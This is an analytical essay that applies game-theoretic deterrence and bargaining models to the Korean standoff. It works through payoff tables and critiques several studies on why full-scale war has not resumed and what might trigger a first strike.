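Zagare and Kilgour avoid the contradiction by letting preferences vary. In their terms, a threat is capable if the other side prefers the status quo to the war that would follow. It is credible if the side making it would rather fight than give in. They call a government with that preference "hard" and one that would rather give in "soft". Opponents cannot see this preference, so a government's credibility is the probability they assign to its being hard. The "perfect" in the theory's name refers to Selten's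 rule against empty threats, not to deterrence that never fails.

### How deterrence gives way to attack

The simpler game has one challenger, here North Korea, and one defender, South Korea.

```
North Korea: challenge?
├─ no  → status quo
└─ yes → South Korea: resist?
         ├─ no  → South Korea concedes
         └─ yes → North Korea: hold firm?
                  ├─ no  → North Korea backs down
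                  └─ yes → war
```

North Korea likes a South Korean concession best and the status quo second. A hard North prefers war to backing down, and a soft North prefers backing down. South Korea prefers the status quo or a Northern retreat to war or conceding. A hard South would rather fight than concede. The numbers below are illustrative but follow these rankings.

| Outcome | Hard North | Soft North | Hard South | Soft South |
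|---|---|---|---|---|
| South concedes | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Status quo | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| War | 20 | −50 | 50 | −20 |
| North backs down | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose the South thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the North is hard, and a challenge from the North doesn't change that estimate. A soft South then gets 20 on average by resisting and 30 by conceding, so it concedes. A hard South resists.

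A hard North that challenges therefore gets 100 from a soft South and 20 from a hard one. If the North puts the chance of a hard South at 60 per cent, a hard North averages 52 from challenging and a soft North averages 40. Both are less than the 60 it already has, so neither type challenges. If the South's credibility falls and the North puts that chance at 45 per cent, a hard North averages 64 and challenges, while a soft North averages 55 and does not. At 30 per cent, the averages are 76 and 70, so both types challenge.

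The next table shows how often each outcome occurs, assuming that both sides' beliefs are accurate.

| South's credibility | Who challenges | Status quo | South concedes | North backs down | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Neither type | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | Hard North only | 40% | 33% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | Both types | 0% | 70% | 12% | 18% |

War is most likely in the middle row. When credibility falls further, the North challenges more often but the South usually concedes.

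If a hard North values victory at *V*, the status quo at *Q* and war at *W*, the South's credibility must be at least (*V* − *Q*)/(*V* − *W*) to deter it. Here the threshold is 40/80, or 50 per cent. The formula shows why deterrence needs a capable threat. If the North valued war at 70, more than the status quo, the threshold would exceed 100 per cent, and no amount of South Korean resolve would deter it.

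The formula also shows why more destructive weapons eventually stop helping. As the value of war to a hard North falls from 20 to 0, the threshold drops from 50 to 40 per cent. Below 0, the North would rather back down than fight, so it is no longer hard. The value of war then no longer affects its decision to challenge, and the threshold stays at 40 per cent. Zagare therefore favours "minimum deterrence", a force that can hurt an opponent enough to deter it without being needlessly large.

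Bluffing appears when both sides have low credibility. In this example, the South's credibility stays at 30 per cent, but the South now sees only a 20 per cent chance that the North is hard. If both types of North always challenged, even a soft South would resist, because most challenges would be bluffs. If only a hard North challenged, a soft South would always concede, and a soft North would start to bluff. As in the one-bet poker game, each side has to mix its choices. A soft North challenges a quarter of the time, which makes half of all challenges bluffs. A soft South resists one challenge in seven, which brings the total rate of resistance to 40 per cent. The chance of war is then 8 per cent, because war requires a hard North to challenge and the South to resist.

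Even with low credibility, the South may still deter the North. Neither type of North challenges if it expects a soft South to resist often enough, which is at least two times in seven when the South's credibility is 30 per cent. But a soft South would resist only if it thought an unexpected challenge was at least as likely to be a bluff as to be real. This belief is strange in the 60 per cent case, because the South already thought the North was probably hard, and a hard North has more to gain from challenging.

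### When either side may challenge

In the mutual game, both governments decide at the same time whether to challenge. If both do, there is war. If only one does, the other can retaliate or give in. Each government likes winning best and the status quo second. Only a "hard" government prefers war to giving in.

Peace is an equilibrium when both sides are credible enough, by the same formula as before, but it is not the only equilibrium in this game. If each side expects a hard opponent to attack anyway, a hard government loses nothing by challenging too, and it wins if the opponent turns out to be soft. Even two governments that are known to be hard and prefer peace to war can end up at peace or at war. Zagare therefore concludes that a capable and credible threat does not guarantee deterrence.

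In some equilibria, one side always attacks when the other's credibility is low. Both sides may bluff when neither has much credibility. Suppose each side values winning at 100, the status quo at 60 and giving in at 0, and has a 10 per cent chance of being hard, meaning that it would rather fight than give in. A soft side values war at −160. In the bluffing equilibrium, a hard side always challenges and a soft side challenges one time in nine, so each side challenges 20 per cent of the time. Both challenge 4 per cent of the time, which leads to war. In a quarter of those wars, both sides are soft and would rather have given in.

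In this model, a soft government bluffs partly to protect itself, because if it never issued a challenge, it would reveal its weakness and invite demands. Zagare and Kilgour warn that a government may start a crisis for this purely defensive reason. An observer who sees only the challenge could easily mistake the motive for ambition.

### Can South Korea deter the North by itself?

Kim Chong Woo argues that because South Korea has no nuclear weapons, its threats are not capable, and it depends totally on the American promise to defend it. Kim asks Washington to do more to reassure its allies, and criticises American officials for playing down North Korea's short-range missile tests. Kim also recommends better missile defences, more protection for civilians and a military unit trained to hunt down the North's leaders.

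These measures would all make war worse for North Korea. The other way to strengthen deterrence is to make peace more attractive. Kim Chong Woo distrusts this approach because Kim Jong Un could change his mind overnight, and because the wages North Korea earned at a joint industrial park in Kaesong could have paid for weapons.

The theory does not support so strong a conclusion about capability. A threat is capable if it would make war worse for North Korea than the status quo, and Zagare says conventional weapons can do this. Kim Chong Woo argues that no state without nuclear weapons has won a war against one that had them, excluding Vietnam and Afghanistan because those wars never endangered the nuclear powers' own territory. But South Korea does not need to win a war to make it worse for the North than the status quo. Whether South Korea could do this alone is unknown, because North Korea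 has faced the alliance throughout the standoff.

Both games also leave out the United States. Zagare and Kilgour model the defence of allies separately, and Zagare finds that extended deterrence becomes harder to maintain as war becomes more damaging. North Korea's long-range missiles would make a war more damaging for Americans. In 2016, Davis, Wilson, Kim and colleagues recalled the Cold War question of whether the United States would risk losing Washington to defend Paris. Their study, *Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula*, was produced by RAND, an American research organisation, and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA). They suggest giving South Koreans a direct role in nuclear missions, as NATO does for some European air forces. The American declaration of 2022 and the joint planning group of 2023 provided some of the reassurance Kim Chong Woo wanted, but the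 North's arsenal has grown in the meantime.

Kim Chong Woo's argument about credibility, which links the shelling of Yeonpyeong to South Korea's failure to retaliate for the sinking of the *Cheonan*, has better support. South Korea fired back when Yeonpyeong was shelled, and North Korea did not act when the South later repeated its drill, which fits this explanation. The South Korean military later allowed frontline commanders to retaliate first and report afterwards.

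But neither game includes attacks that the challenger denies, such as the sinking of the *Cheonan* and the 2015 mine blasts. Quick retaliation is of little use if the defender does not yet know who attacked.

The loudspeaker crisis that followed the mine blasts is also hard to fit into the model. Kim Chong Woo treats North Korea's 48-hour ultimatum as a bluff that failed, because the South held firm and no attack came. But the South did switch off its loudspeakers, as the ultimatum had demanded. Another analyst could count the same crisis as a South Korean concession, or as a compromise, an outcome the model does not include.

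South Korea's drone flights of 2024 fit neither game. In the one-sided game, the South never moves first. In the mutual game, it can challenge the North, but a challenger hopes that the opponent will give in. President Yoon, if the courts are right, wanted the North to retaliate.

### Did North Korea back down in 2018?

Kim Jong Un promised at the Singapore summit to work towards denuclearisation only months after declaring his nuclear force complete. In *The Limits of Classic and Perfect Deterrence Theory*, an undergraduate essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, Moreira argues that neither theory can explain this. Classical theory contradicts itself, for the reason Zagare gives, and perfect deterrence theory fails to predict the result.

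Moreira first rates each player's capabilities and credibility. The United States held 13.94 per cent of the world's military capabilities in 2012, by a standard index, and North Korea held 1.33 per cent. Moreira rates both "very high" because both are in the top fifth of countries. Credibility is the average of four scores from 1 to 3, for factors such as the chance of winning and the political cost of war. Moreira gives averages of 1.8 for the United States and 2.6 for North Korea, and rounds them to "intermediate" and "high". But North Korea's four scores average 2.5, so a slightly lower score on one factor would have made its credibility "intermediate" too.

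In Moreira's account, North Korea challenged the United States with its weapons programme, the United States resisted with sanctions and threats, and North Korea backed down by agreeing to talks. Such a retreat is a normal result of the bluffing equilibrium, where a soft challenger gives up when it meets resistance, so Moreira is wrong to say that the theory did not predict it.

A second version of the game, with the United States as the challenger, has a gap because North Korea cannot change its mind after defying an American demand. The United States can then only back down or go to war.

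Moreira also had to infer North Korea's type from the outcome, classing it as soft because it seemed to concede. Its softness therefore cannot explain the concession. Moreira acknowledges the problem and blames the theory for it. But researchers can sometimes estimate preferences from evidence gathered before the outcome. Zagare cites a statistical test by the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush, who did this for many pairs of states and found general support for the theory's predictions.

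The theory no longer has to explain why North Korea would give up its weapons, since the country kept them. RAND's *Countering the Risks of North Korean Nuclear Weapons* notes that Kim Jong Un continued his build-up despite the pledge. Moreira had allowed that the pledge might turn out to be symbolic, in which case the theory would deserve a new test.

### Does uncertainty protect North Korea?

In *Method to the Madness* (2018), Jaensch, an undergraduate at Trinity College Dublin, argues instead that North Korea survives because Americans cannot be sure whether it could strike back at their cities.

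The model begins with a test of an intercontinental missile. Only North Korea knows whether the missile works, and it announces a success or a failure. The United States then either attacks or withdraws its forces from the region. If the missile does not work, the North cannot strike back, and the United States gets a payoff of 5 for attacking and 1 for withdrawing. If the missile works, the United States gets 0 for attacking and 2 for withdrawing.

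If *q* is the probability that the missile works, attacking is worth 5(1 − *q*) on average and withdrawing is worth 1 + *q*. The two are equal when *q* is two thirds. In Jaensch's two cases, the United States attacks if American intelligence puts *q* at 10 per cent and normally withdraws if it puts *q* at 90 per cent. The announcement is cheap talk and makes no difference, because North Korea wants the Americans to leave whether or not its missile works.

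These results do not quite support Jaensch's conclusion. In the model, North Korea gets its protection from the belief that its missile probably works. If the missile does work, proving it would protect North Korea just as well. Uncertainty helps North Korea only if the missile does not work and the United States guesses wrong. Davis and colleagues describe a real case in which this kind of uncertainty failed. Saddam Hussein had put Iraq's nuclear programme on hold but kept that secret, partly to influence the United States, which invaded in 2003.

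The threshold also depends on Jaensch's choice of numbers. Jaensch values a nuclear strike on American cities at 0, only slightly less than the 1 for an unnecessary withdrawal. If the strike is valued at −100 instead, the United States should attack only when it sees less than a 4 per cent chance that the missile works. Jaensch suggests adding a third option, leaving things as they are, worth between 2 and 5. If this is worth 3, the United States never withdraws, and with the more realistic −100 for a nuclear strike, it attacks only when that chance is below 2 per cent.

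The original model fits the record poorly. It implies that the United States should have attacked during the decades when North Korea had no missile that could reach America. Yet the Americans held back in 1969 and 1994, partly because a war would have devastated South Korea, a factor the model omits. They have not withdrawn since 2017 either. North Korea has also shown off newer long-range missiles, as a government would if it thought proving its strength was safer than leaving it in doubt.

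### Which Kim Jong Un?

An analyst has to choose payoffs for a leader whose aims are disputed. The RAND-KIDA study gives the example of an adversary preparing for war, whose leader may think he can win, may be blustering, or may be frightened and trying to deter an attack. *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (Davis, 2016) recommends keeping several models of an opponent's reasoning instead of relying on one best estimate, because such estimates have often been wrong. Researchers have built such models of Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il, Kim Jong Un's father.

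The one-sided deterrence game shows how much the choice can matter. The table uses the same formula as before and changes only what a hard North Korea wants.

| Assumption about North Korea | Victory | Status quo | War | Credibility the South needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| It no longer seeks unification | 80 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Foreign support makes peace better | 100 | 70 | 20 | 38% |
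| Foreign support makes peace and war better | 100 | 70 | 40 | 50% |
| It wants only a small concession | 65 | 60 | 20 | 11% |
| It expects an attack whatever it does | 100 | 30 | 20 | 88% |

Kim Chong Woo assumed in 2020 that the North placed a high value on unifying Korea under its own rule. Kim Jong Un has since renounced unification. If he meant it, he values victory less, and the South needs less credibility. But if Han is right that the North now wants to coerce the South, these changes may be small.

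Kim Chong Woo also expected sanctions to make the status quo harder for North Korea to bear, which would raise the threshold. Since then, the North has signed a treaty with Russia and received Xi's promise of "firm support". This support probably makes peace more comfortable for the North, but Russian help could also make war look less hopeless. The two effects cancel out in the fourth row.

Minor demands are not necessarily easy to deter, even though the threshold for a small concession is low, because South Korea is also less likely to risk war over them and its credibility would therefore be lower. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence is crumbling in Korea* (2024) considers deterrence far more likely to fail through limited coercion than through an all-out attempt to conquer the South.

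The last row bears on Kim Chong Woo's advice to display stealth fighters and prepare a unit to kill the North's leaders. If these steps only lower the value of war from 20 to 10, the threshold falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If they also frighten Kim Jong Un enough to lower the value of the status quo from 60 to 50, the threshold rises to 56 per cent and deterrence becomes harder. The formula cannot show which effect would occur. Jackson's analysis with the Theory of Moves had a similar weakness, because the outcome depended on whether the United States preferred force to sanctions.

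Better payoff estimates would not fix a model that left out something a government could do. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) describes one way to find such gaps. Analysts built a model of a Korean crisis and then ran a war game in Seoul in which people made the decisions. The game confirmed much of the model but revealed shortcomings, so the analysts added new options and considerations. A war game might likewise have revealed that Jaensch's model needed a third option and that Moreira's needed another move, but it could not have shown what Kim Jong Un would do, because he would not have taken part.

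The RAND-KIDA study suggested in 2016 that fear of secret American capabilities might lead Kim Jong Un to delegate authority over his forces in dangerous ways. The study makes no single prediction, but this warning looks perceptive because North Korea's 2022 law, which provides for an automatic nuclear strike, appears to be a step toward such delegation. The law may itself be a bluff, since outsiders cannot check whether North Korean officers have orders to carry it out.

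## Why has full-scale war not resumed?

Idomoto and Kang use the bargaining theory of war to explain why full-scale war has not resumed in Korea. The theory builds on Fearon's point that two governments can nearly always find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. It holds that war breaks out if the sides misjudge each other's strength or resolve, if power is shifting quickly and one side cannot commit to keeping a promise, or if one side finds the existing arrangement worse than war. Idomoto and Kang find none of these conditions in Korea and conclude that the peninsula is more stable than most commentators think.

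### What each side knows

North Korea's conventional forces are widely known to be weak. Its tanks are old, its pilots are barely trained, and in 2022 it had only two large surface warships, both built in the 1970s, although it has launched new destroyers since. South Korea commits 200,000 of its own troops to annual exercises with the United States, more than twice the roughly 90,000 people in NATO's biggest exercise since the Cold War. According to United Nations figures, the South's economy was about 20 times the size of the North's in 1990, 56 times in 2000 and 112 times in 2023. *Deterring a Nuclear North Korea* (Roehrig and Logan, 2024) uses an estimate that implies a ratio of about 50 to 1, but the South is far richer by either measure. Idomoto and Kang think the North's nuclear weapons would greatly increase an attacker's losses but would not help the North win a war.

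Resolve is harder to observe, so they look for costly signals.

| Signal | Sender | Why it is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending of about 26.4% of GDP (2019) | North Korea | Money already spent |
| Military spending of about 2.6% of GDP (2023) | South Korea | Money already spent |
| 28,500 troops in South Korea | United States | Money already spent, and an attack would probably kill Americans |
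| Defence treaty and public promises | United States | Breaking them would damage its reputation |
| Limited clashes, such as Yeonpyeong | Both Koreas | Casualties and a risk of escalation |

North Korea spends 26.4 per cent of its GDP on its military, compared with 2.6 per cent in the South and a world average of about 2 per cent. On United Nations GDP figures for 2023, the North's share comes to about $4 billion and the South's to about $48 billion. The North's share is so high partly because a poor country that faces a rich one has to spend much of its income on even a mediocre army. The Kim family also needs soldiers to protect it from its own people, and would have to pay for them even if it had no foreign enemies.

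The wording of North Korea's threats better supports Idomoto and Kang. They point out that foreign reports often quote the promise of a "sea of fire" but leave out its condition, usually that someone attacks the North first. American and South Korean officials believe this threat, and North Korean leaders have good reason to believe the alliance would also fight back.

If this is right, the standoff involves less bluffing than the poker comparison suggests. In the one-bet game, a third of a good player's bets are bluffs, and the opponent has to guess which ones. In Korea, each government would probably carry out its threats if the other invaded, and both know it. Bluffing still occurs over smaller stakes. Before it repeated its artillery drill in December 2010, for instance, South Korea could not tell whether the North would shell the island again.

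Idomoto and Kang accept that such misjudgements happen, but argue that small clashes make the peninsula more stable because they show that both sides are willing to fight. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument, because a clash can teach a side about the other's resolve only if that side was unsure of it, and in that case the information problem was larger than they claim.

A clash can also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Suppose it carries a 3 per cent risk of war, but what the two sides learn from it cuts the yearly risk from 2 to 1 per cent. The clash then makes war less likely overall only if that reduction lasts more than about three years. If the clash were more dangerous, the reduction would have to last longer.

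### Promises that neither side can make binding

North Korea cannot commit itself to permanent disarmament. The United States has asked for disarmament that is "complete, verifiable, and irreversible", but a country that dismantled every bomb and factory could still rebuild them. The United States also cannot guarantee that a future president would not attack a disarmed North Korea. A treaty or an embassy in Pyongyang would not solve this, because a later government could abandon either.

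Deterrence requires, as Schelling noted, a promise to spare an opponent who complies. *Is There a Need for an Update of the Theory of Deterrence?* (Kivimäki, 2022) explains that the Soviet Union did not have to trust that promise during the Cold War, because it could destroy the United States in return. North Korea had no such protection while it was still deciding whether to build a bomb.

The 1994 agreement to freeze the North's reactor is Kivimäki's main example. Plutonium production at Yongbyon stopped, but two years later American officials were still negotiating over who would pay for the reactors they had promised. Congress later held up money for fuel oil and resisted lifting sanctions. Stephen Bosworth, who ran the organisation responsible for the new reactors, called the agreement "a political orphan within two weeks after its signature".

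That account is somewhat too favourable to North Korea. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, reported in 1999 that he was seriously concerned that North Korea might be continuing weapons work, and accusations that it was secretly enriching uranium followed in 2002. Each government had reason to suspect that the other was taking the benefits of the deal without keeping its own commitments.

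Smaller exchanges have sometimes worked. In late 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and in January 1992 North Korea signed an agreement to admit inspectors. Neither step required much trust, since the United States could have brought its weapons back and North Korea could have expelled the inspectors. Giving up a finished arsenal is a much larger step, and Kim shows no interest in it. *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told a party meeting in June that expanding the nuclear forces was the right course.

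### When a shift in power leads to war

These commitment problems have produced a stalemate but not a war. According to Idomoto and Kang, the stalemate will last unless the balance of power changes quickly.

An example shows why speed matters. Two countries have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. The stronger one can take all of this year's money without a fight. It could instead start a war, which would cost it $20 and give it an 80 per cent chance of winning everything in both years. War is therefore worth $140 to it on average. If it keeps the peace, its rival will make a take-it-or-leave-it demand next year, and refusing will mean war.

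Suppose the stronger country's chance of winning will slip to 70 per cent by next year. A war over next year's $100 would be worth $50 to it, so the rival must leave it at least that much. It can count on $150 in total, so it does better to wait. If its chance will fall to 30 per cent, the rival only has to leave it $10. Peace is then worth $110, so the stronger country attacks this year. Both countries would be better off if the rival promised to hand over $50 next year and kept its promise, but when the time came, the rival would have no reason to keep it.

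South Korea's economy overtook the North's decades ago. In 1978 the scholar Hakjoon Kim warned that the North might attack while it still had a military advantage. Others repeated the warning into the 1990s, but the North never attacked. Idomoto and Kang argue that the South is now so far ahead that a wider gap would make little difference.

This explains why the North has little reason to start a war before it falls further behind, but not why the alliance let the North build nuclear weapons. Idomoto and Kang reply that these weapons do not change who would win, but in the example the cost of war matters as much as the chance of winning. Suppose the stronger country will keep its 80 per cent chance of winning, but its rival's new weapons will raise the cost of war from $20 this year to $70 next year. As before, the stronger country can count on only $10 next year, so it attacks this year.

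The alliance faced roughly this choice in 1994, when American officials studied a strike on Yongbyon. In *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, Park and Kidron (2026) think that South Korea's refusal to accept the losses of a war prevented the strike. President Kim Young-sam summoned the American ambassador and pleaded against it, then told Clinton that a war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. Fourteen years later, Kim told an American diplomat that he regretted stopping the strike.

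The example gives the same result if war is already expensive this year. If war costs $70, attacking is worth $90, less than the $100 the stronger country can take this year even if it gets nothing afterwards. Park and Kidron contrast South Korea with Israel, which used force against nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. They attribute the difference to willingness, but South Korea was probably reluctant largely because its capital was within range of North Korean artillery.

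The shift was probably most dangerous while North Korea was building its first few bombs. Going from 60 warheads to 70 adds much less to the damage a war would do, so Idomoto and Kang's reassurance applies better to 2026 than to 1994.

Idomoto and Kang also consider whether North Korea's leaders might find peace unbearable. In 1994 the scholar Ahn Byung-joon predicted that Kim Jong Il's rule would be short, and thirty years later Chung Min Lee described similar crises converging under Kim's son, Kim Jong Un. In between, the regime survived a famine that killed more than half a million people. Even a collapse need not lead to war, as the end of the Soviet Union showed. Idomoto and Kang worry most about a palace revolt, a succession crisis or a loss of control over the army.

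Their evidence is thinnest on what they call tacit bargaining, the unspoken limits that both sides observe. They see no major change in it apart from the rhetoric, but they say little about what the limits are. The main sign that the bargain still holds is therefore the absence of war, which the bargain is supposed to explain.

### Threats and assurances

Roehrig and Logan reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They look for a clear demand, a credible threat and a credible assurance, judging all three from North Korea's point of view.

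The alliance clearly demands that North Korea neither invade nor use nuclear weapons, and it backs that demand with a strong threat. It relies on both deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that it would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces an attacker that it would suffer too much even if it succeeded. North Korea lacks the fuel and spare parts to sustain a major offensive for more than 30 to 60 days. If it invaded, it would soon have to choose between defeat and nuclear weapons, and Roehrig and Logan think using them would end the regime.

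The threat of retaliation also deters the alliance. A 2020 RAND study estimated that North Korean artillery and rockets could cause more than 100,000 casualties in an hour. This would help explain why the United States was cautious long before the North had nuclear weapons.

*Can an arms race promote stability?* (2023) disputes how much credit the American guarantee deserves and argues that the arms race between the two Koreas has itself kept the peace. The history alone cannot show which mattered more, because South Korea has had both an American guarantee and a large army of its own since 1953.

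The alliance's assurances are weaker than its threats. Roehrig and Logan report a 2021 study by Jordan Bernhardt and Lauren Sukin, who found that North Korea reacts more aggressively to more threatening military exercises. If so, an exercise meant to reassure South Koreans can convince Kim that the alliance might attack whatever he does. North Korean officials also remember Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003. When the United States and its allies bombed Libya in 2011, North Korea's state news agency called the disarmament deal a trick.

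### San Francisco for Seoul

For most of the standoff, the United States could defend South Korea without risking its own cities. North Korea's long-range missiles have made that doubtful, although nobody outside the country knows whether they would deliver a working warhead. Roehrig and Logan raise the common question of whether an American president would trade San Francisco for Seoul. The European Leadership Network (2024) describes the view that North Korea could make a limited nuclear attack on the South and use its long-range missiles to deter the United States from retaliating.

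Doubt about American retaliation may matter less to North Korea than to South Korea. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, said of the Cold War that American retaliation had to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. The 5 per cent figure is plausible if losing would ruin the invader. Suppose an invader values victory at 100, the status quo at 60 and a ruinous war at −700, and cannot call off the invasion once it has begun. A 5 per cent chance of ruin lowers the average value of invading from 100 to 60, no better than the status quo.

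The American troops in South Korea are meant to make it more likely that the United States would fight if the North attacked. Ships and aircraft can leave when a crisis starts, but soldiers near the border would probably be among the first casualties, and an American president would find it hard to ignore their deaths. American command of the combined forces in wartime also ties the two countries together and gives Washington a way to restrain Seoul.

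Some of these signals have weakened since Idomoto and Kang wrote. The number of American troops assigned to South Korea fell from 23,372 in March 2026 to 22,332 in September, according to *US troop rotations amid 'strategic flexibility' push offer Seoul stronger deterrence* (Hwang, 2026). Units on temporary rotation bring the total back to 28,500. The American commander, General Xavier Brunson, says that capabilities matter more than numbers. A rotating soldier is as exposed to a North Korean attack as any other, but a president can reduce a rotating force by not sending the next unit, which attracts less attention than closing a base.

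In August, Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint exercises hours before one was due to begin, complaining about the cost and about Seoul's refusal to join in action against Iran (Pitas, Lawder and Kim, 2026, *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). The allies then shortened the drills and scaled back field training (Lee and Kim, 2026, *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*). In October they postponed their annual defence meeting to early 2027, although both ministers reaffirmed the alliance's defence posture (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

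Smaller exercises could strengthen deterrence by making the alliance's assurances to North Korea more believable. Trump called the drills a hostile signal to the North, but he also used the reductions to punish an ally, so Kim could just as easily conclude that the United States is losing interest in defending the South.

The war with Iran may also have made the American promise to end Kim's regime after a nuclear attack sound less certain. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that the Iranian regime survived even though the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and had excellent intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. The United States would know much less about where Kim was. Still, American retaliation for a nuclear attack might go far beyond the strikes on Iran, and by Healey's reasoning the threat can deter Kim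 even if he is not sure that it would succeed.

### Safety from large wars and room for small ones

The same reasoning does little to deter small attacks. An American president might risk a great deal to stop an invasion, but not to avenge a sunken ship. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If two nuclear-armed rivals are confident that neither will start a major war, each may feel safer making limited attacks.

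Narang and Panda (2017), in *Nuclear Stability, Conventional Instability*, use Pakistan to work out what this might mean for Korea. In 1965 Pakistan sent fighters into Indian-held Kashmir, and India responded by attacking across the international border. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops again crossed into Kashmir, near Kargil. India drove them out but avoided using force on the Pakistani side of the line dividing the region. Nuclear weapons may have made India's response milder, but Pakistan gained no territory either time.

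Pakistan did not try to seize land again. Militants based in Pakistan attacked Indian cities instead, most notoriously Mumbai in 2008, and India chose not to retaliate with force. Narang and Panda expected North Korean provocations to be similarly limited and short-lived. But India has since become less patient and has bombed targets in Pakistan after militant attacks in 2019 and 2025. The Stimson Center warns South Korea against copying this kind of escalation.

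The Korean record gives the paradox little support. North Korea took great risks before it had nuclear weapons. It tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, shot down an American aircraft in 1969 and bombed a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing 115 people. The two attacks of 2010 came after its first nuclear test in 2006, which fits the paradox. But its arsenal has become much larger since then, and nobody died in the crises of 2015, 2017 and 2024. Roehrig (2016), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and the Stability-Instability Paradox*, doubts that the weapons have made the North more willing to take risks and mentions the possibility that they have made it more cautious.

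Comparing the years before and after 2006 is an imperfect test of the paradox, though. North Korea's artillery already made a major war too destructive for the alliance in the 1960s, so the paradox may have applied long before the North had a bomb. In that case, nuclear weapons would have added little to the North's existing freedom to carry out limited attacks.

Roehrig and Logan take small attacks seriously mainly because they could escalate. They think a war is most likely to begin with an escalating crisis rather than a planned invasion. Deterring full-scale war is therefore less reassuring if the two sides keep having small accidental clashes.

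### What 73 peaceful years can show

Idomoto and Kang treat the long absence of war as evidence that the peninsula is stable. One way to gauge the strength of that evidence is to assume that the risk of full-scale war, *p*, is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of 73 peaceful years in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁷³.

| Yearly risk of war | Chance of 73 peaceful years | Chance of war in the next 30 years |
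|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 3% |
| 1% | 48% | 26% |
| 2% | 23% | 45% |
| 4% | 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 96% |

A 10 per cent annual risk of full-scale war is practically impossible to reconcile with such a long peace, and 4 per cent is hard to believe. At 1 per cent, however, the chance of a peace this long is about 50 per cent. The record also does little to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, because a peace this long is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. But war in the next 30 years is almost nine times as likely at the higher risk. Someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should still give the higher one about a one in three chance of being correct.

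Korea attracts attention partly because its armistice has lasted so long, which weakens the evidence further. If twenty rivalries each had a 4 per cent yearly risk of war, about one would stay peaceful for 73 years by luck, and scholars would probably try to explain its stability.

The risk has surely not been constant either. *Why Does North Korea Engage in Provocations?* finds that the best predictor of a North Korean provocation is another recent one, although later ones tend to be less serious. If the danger of war also comes in clusters, we can learn very little from most years. If the risk was 0.2 per cent in each of 68 ordinary years and 10 per cent in each of five crisis years, the chance of no war would be 52 per cent. That is slightly higher than with a steady annual risk of 1 per cent, but almost four fifths of the danger would have come from the five crisis years.

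Counting crises instead of years makes the sample much smaller. The standoff has produced at least eight serious crises since 1968, none of which led to full-scale war. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, there would still have been a 43 per cent chance that none led to war. Even if the risk had been 31 per cent in each crisis, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of the same outcome.

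Some of those outcomes depended on events that could easily have gone differently, such as Carter's visit to Pyongyang in 1994 and the American appeals to South Korea for restraint in 2010. The alliance exists partly to restrain Seoul, so the success of those appeals was not pure luck, but nobody could have been sure of it beforehand.

Of the 73 years without full-scale war, 53 passed before North Korea's first nuclear test. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted in Asia Times, says that war is "extremely unlikely" now that both sides have nuclear weapons. He may be right, but those 53 years are not evidence for his explanation. Nor do they show how the United States behaves when its own cities may be at risk. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and even if the risk of war since then had been 10 per cent a year, there would have been a 39 per cent chance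 of nine peaceful years. The cuts to American exercises are less than four months old, which is too recent to judge their effect.

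## What could make either side strike first?

Neither Korea has much to gain from starting a war it could avoid. But a government that believes an attack is imminent may strike first to fight on its own terms rather than the enemy's. It may do so even if that belief is wrong, so two governments that both want peace can still frighten each other into war.

### How fear of an attack spreads

Suppose, for illustration, that a government loses 100 if its enemy strikes first and nothing if neither side attacks. If it strikes first itself, it loses 60, because the enemy hits back with whatever survives. A government that thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely loses 50 on average by waiting, so it waits. At 70 per cent it would lose 70 on average by waiting, so it strikes. In this example, the government strikes first whenever it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely.

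Now suppose better targeting lets the government destroy more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, reducing its loss from striking first to 20. The threshold falls to 20 per cent. At 30 per cent suspicion, the government would previously have gone on alert, but now it attacks.

Each government also has to consider how much the other fears an attack, a problem Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and knows only roughly how much the other would lose by striking first. If that loss could be anything from 40 to 80, a 10 per cent chance of being attacked is too small to make either side strike out of fear, so the danger stays at 10 per cent.

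If a side's loss from striking first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, there is a one in four chance that it is below 10, in which case a 10 per cent fear of being attacked is enough to make that side strike. Each side must therefore add a quarter of the remaining 90 per cent to its estimate that the other will attack, raising it from 10 to 32.5 per cent, which makes the other side more frightened in turn.

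| Step in the reasoning | Estimated chance that the other side attacks | Chance that this much fear would make a government strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 81% |
| 3 | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Only more thinking leads from one of these steps to the next. Real leaders seldom reason through every step, and they can talk to each other, though Kim Jong Un says he has no business dealing with the South.

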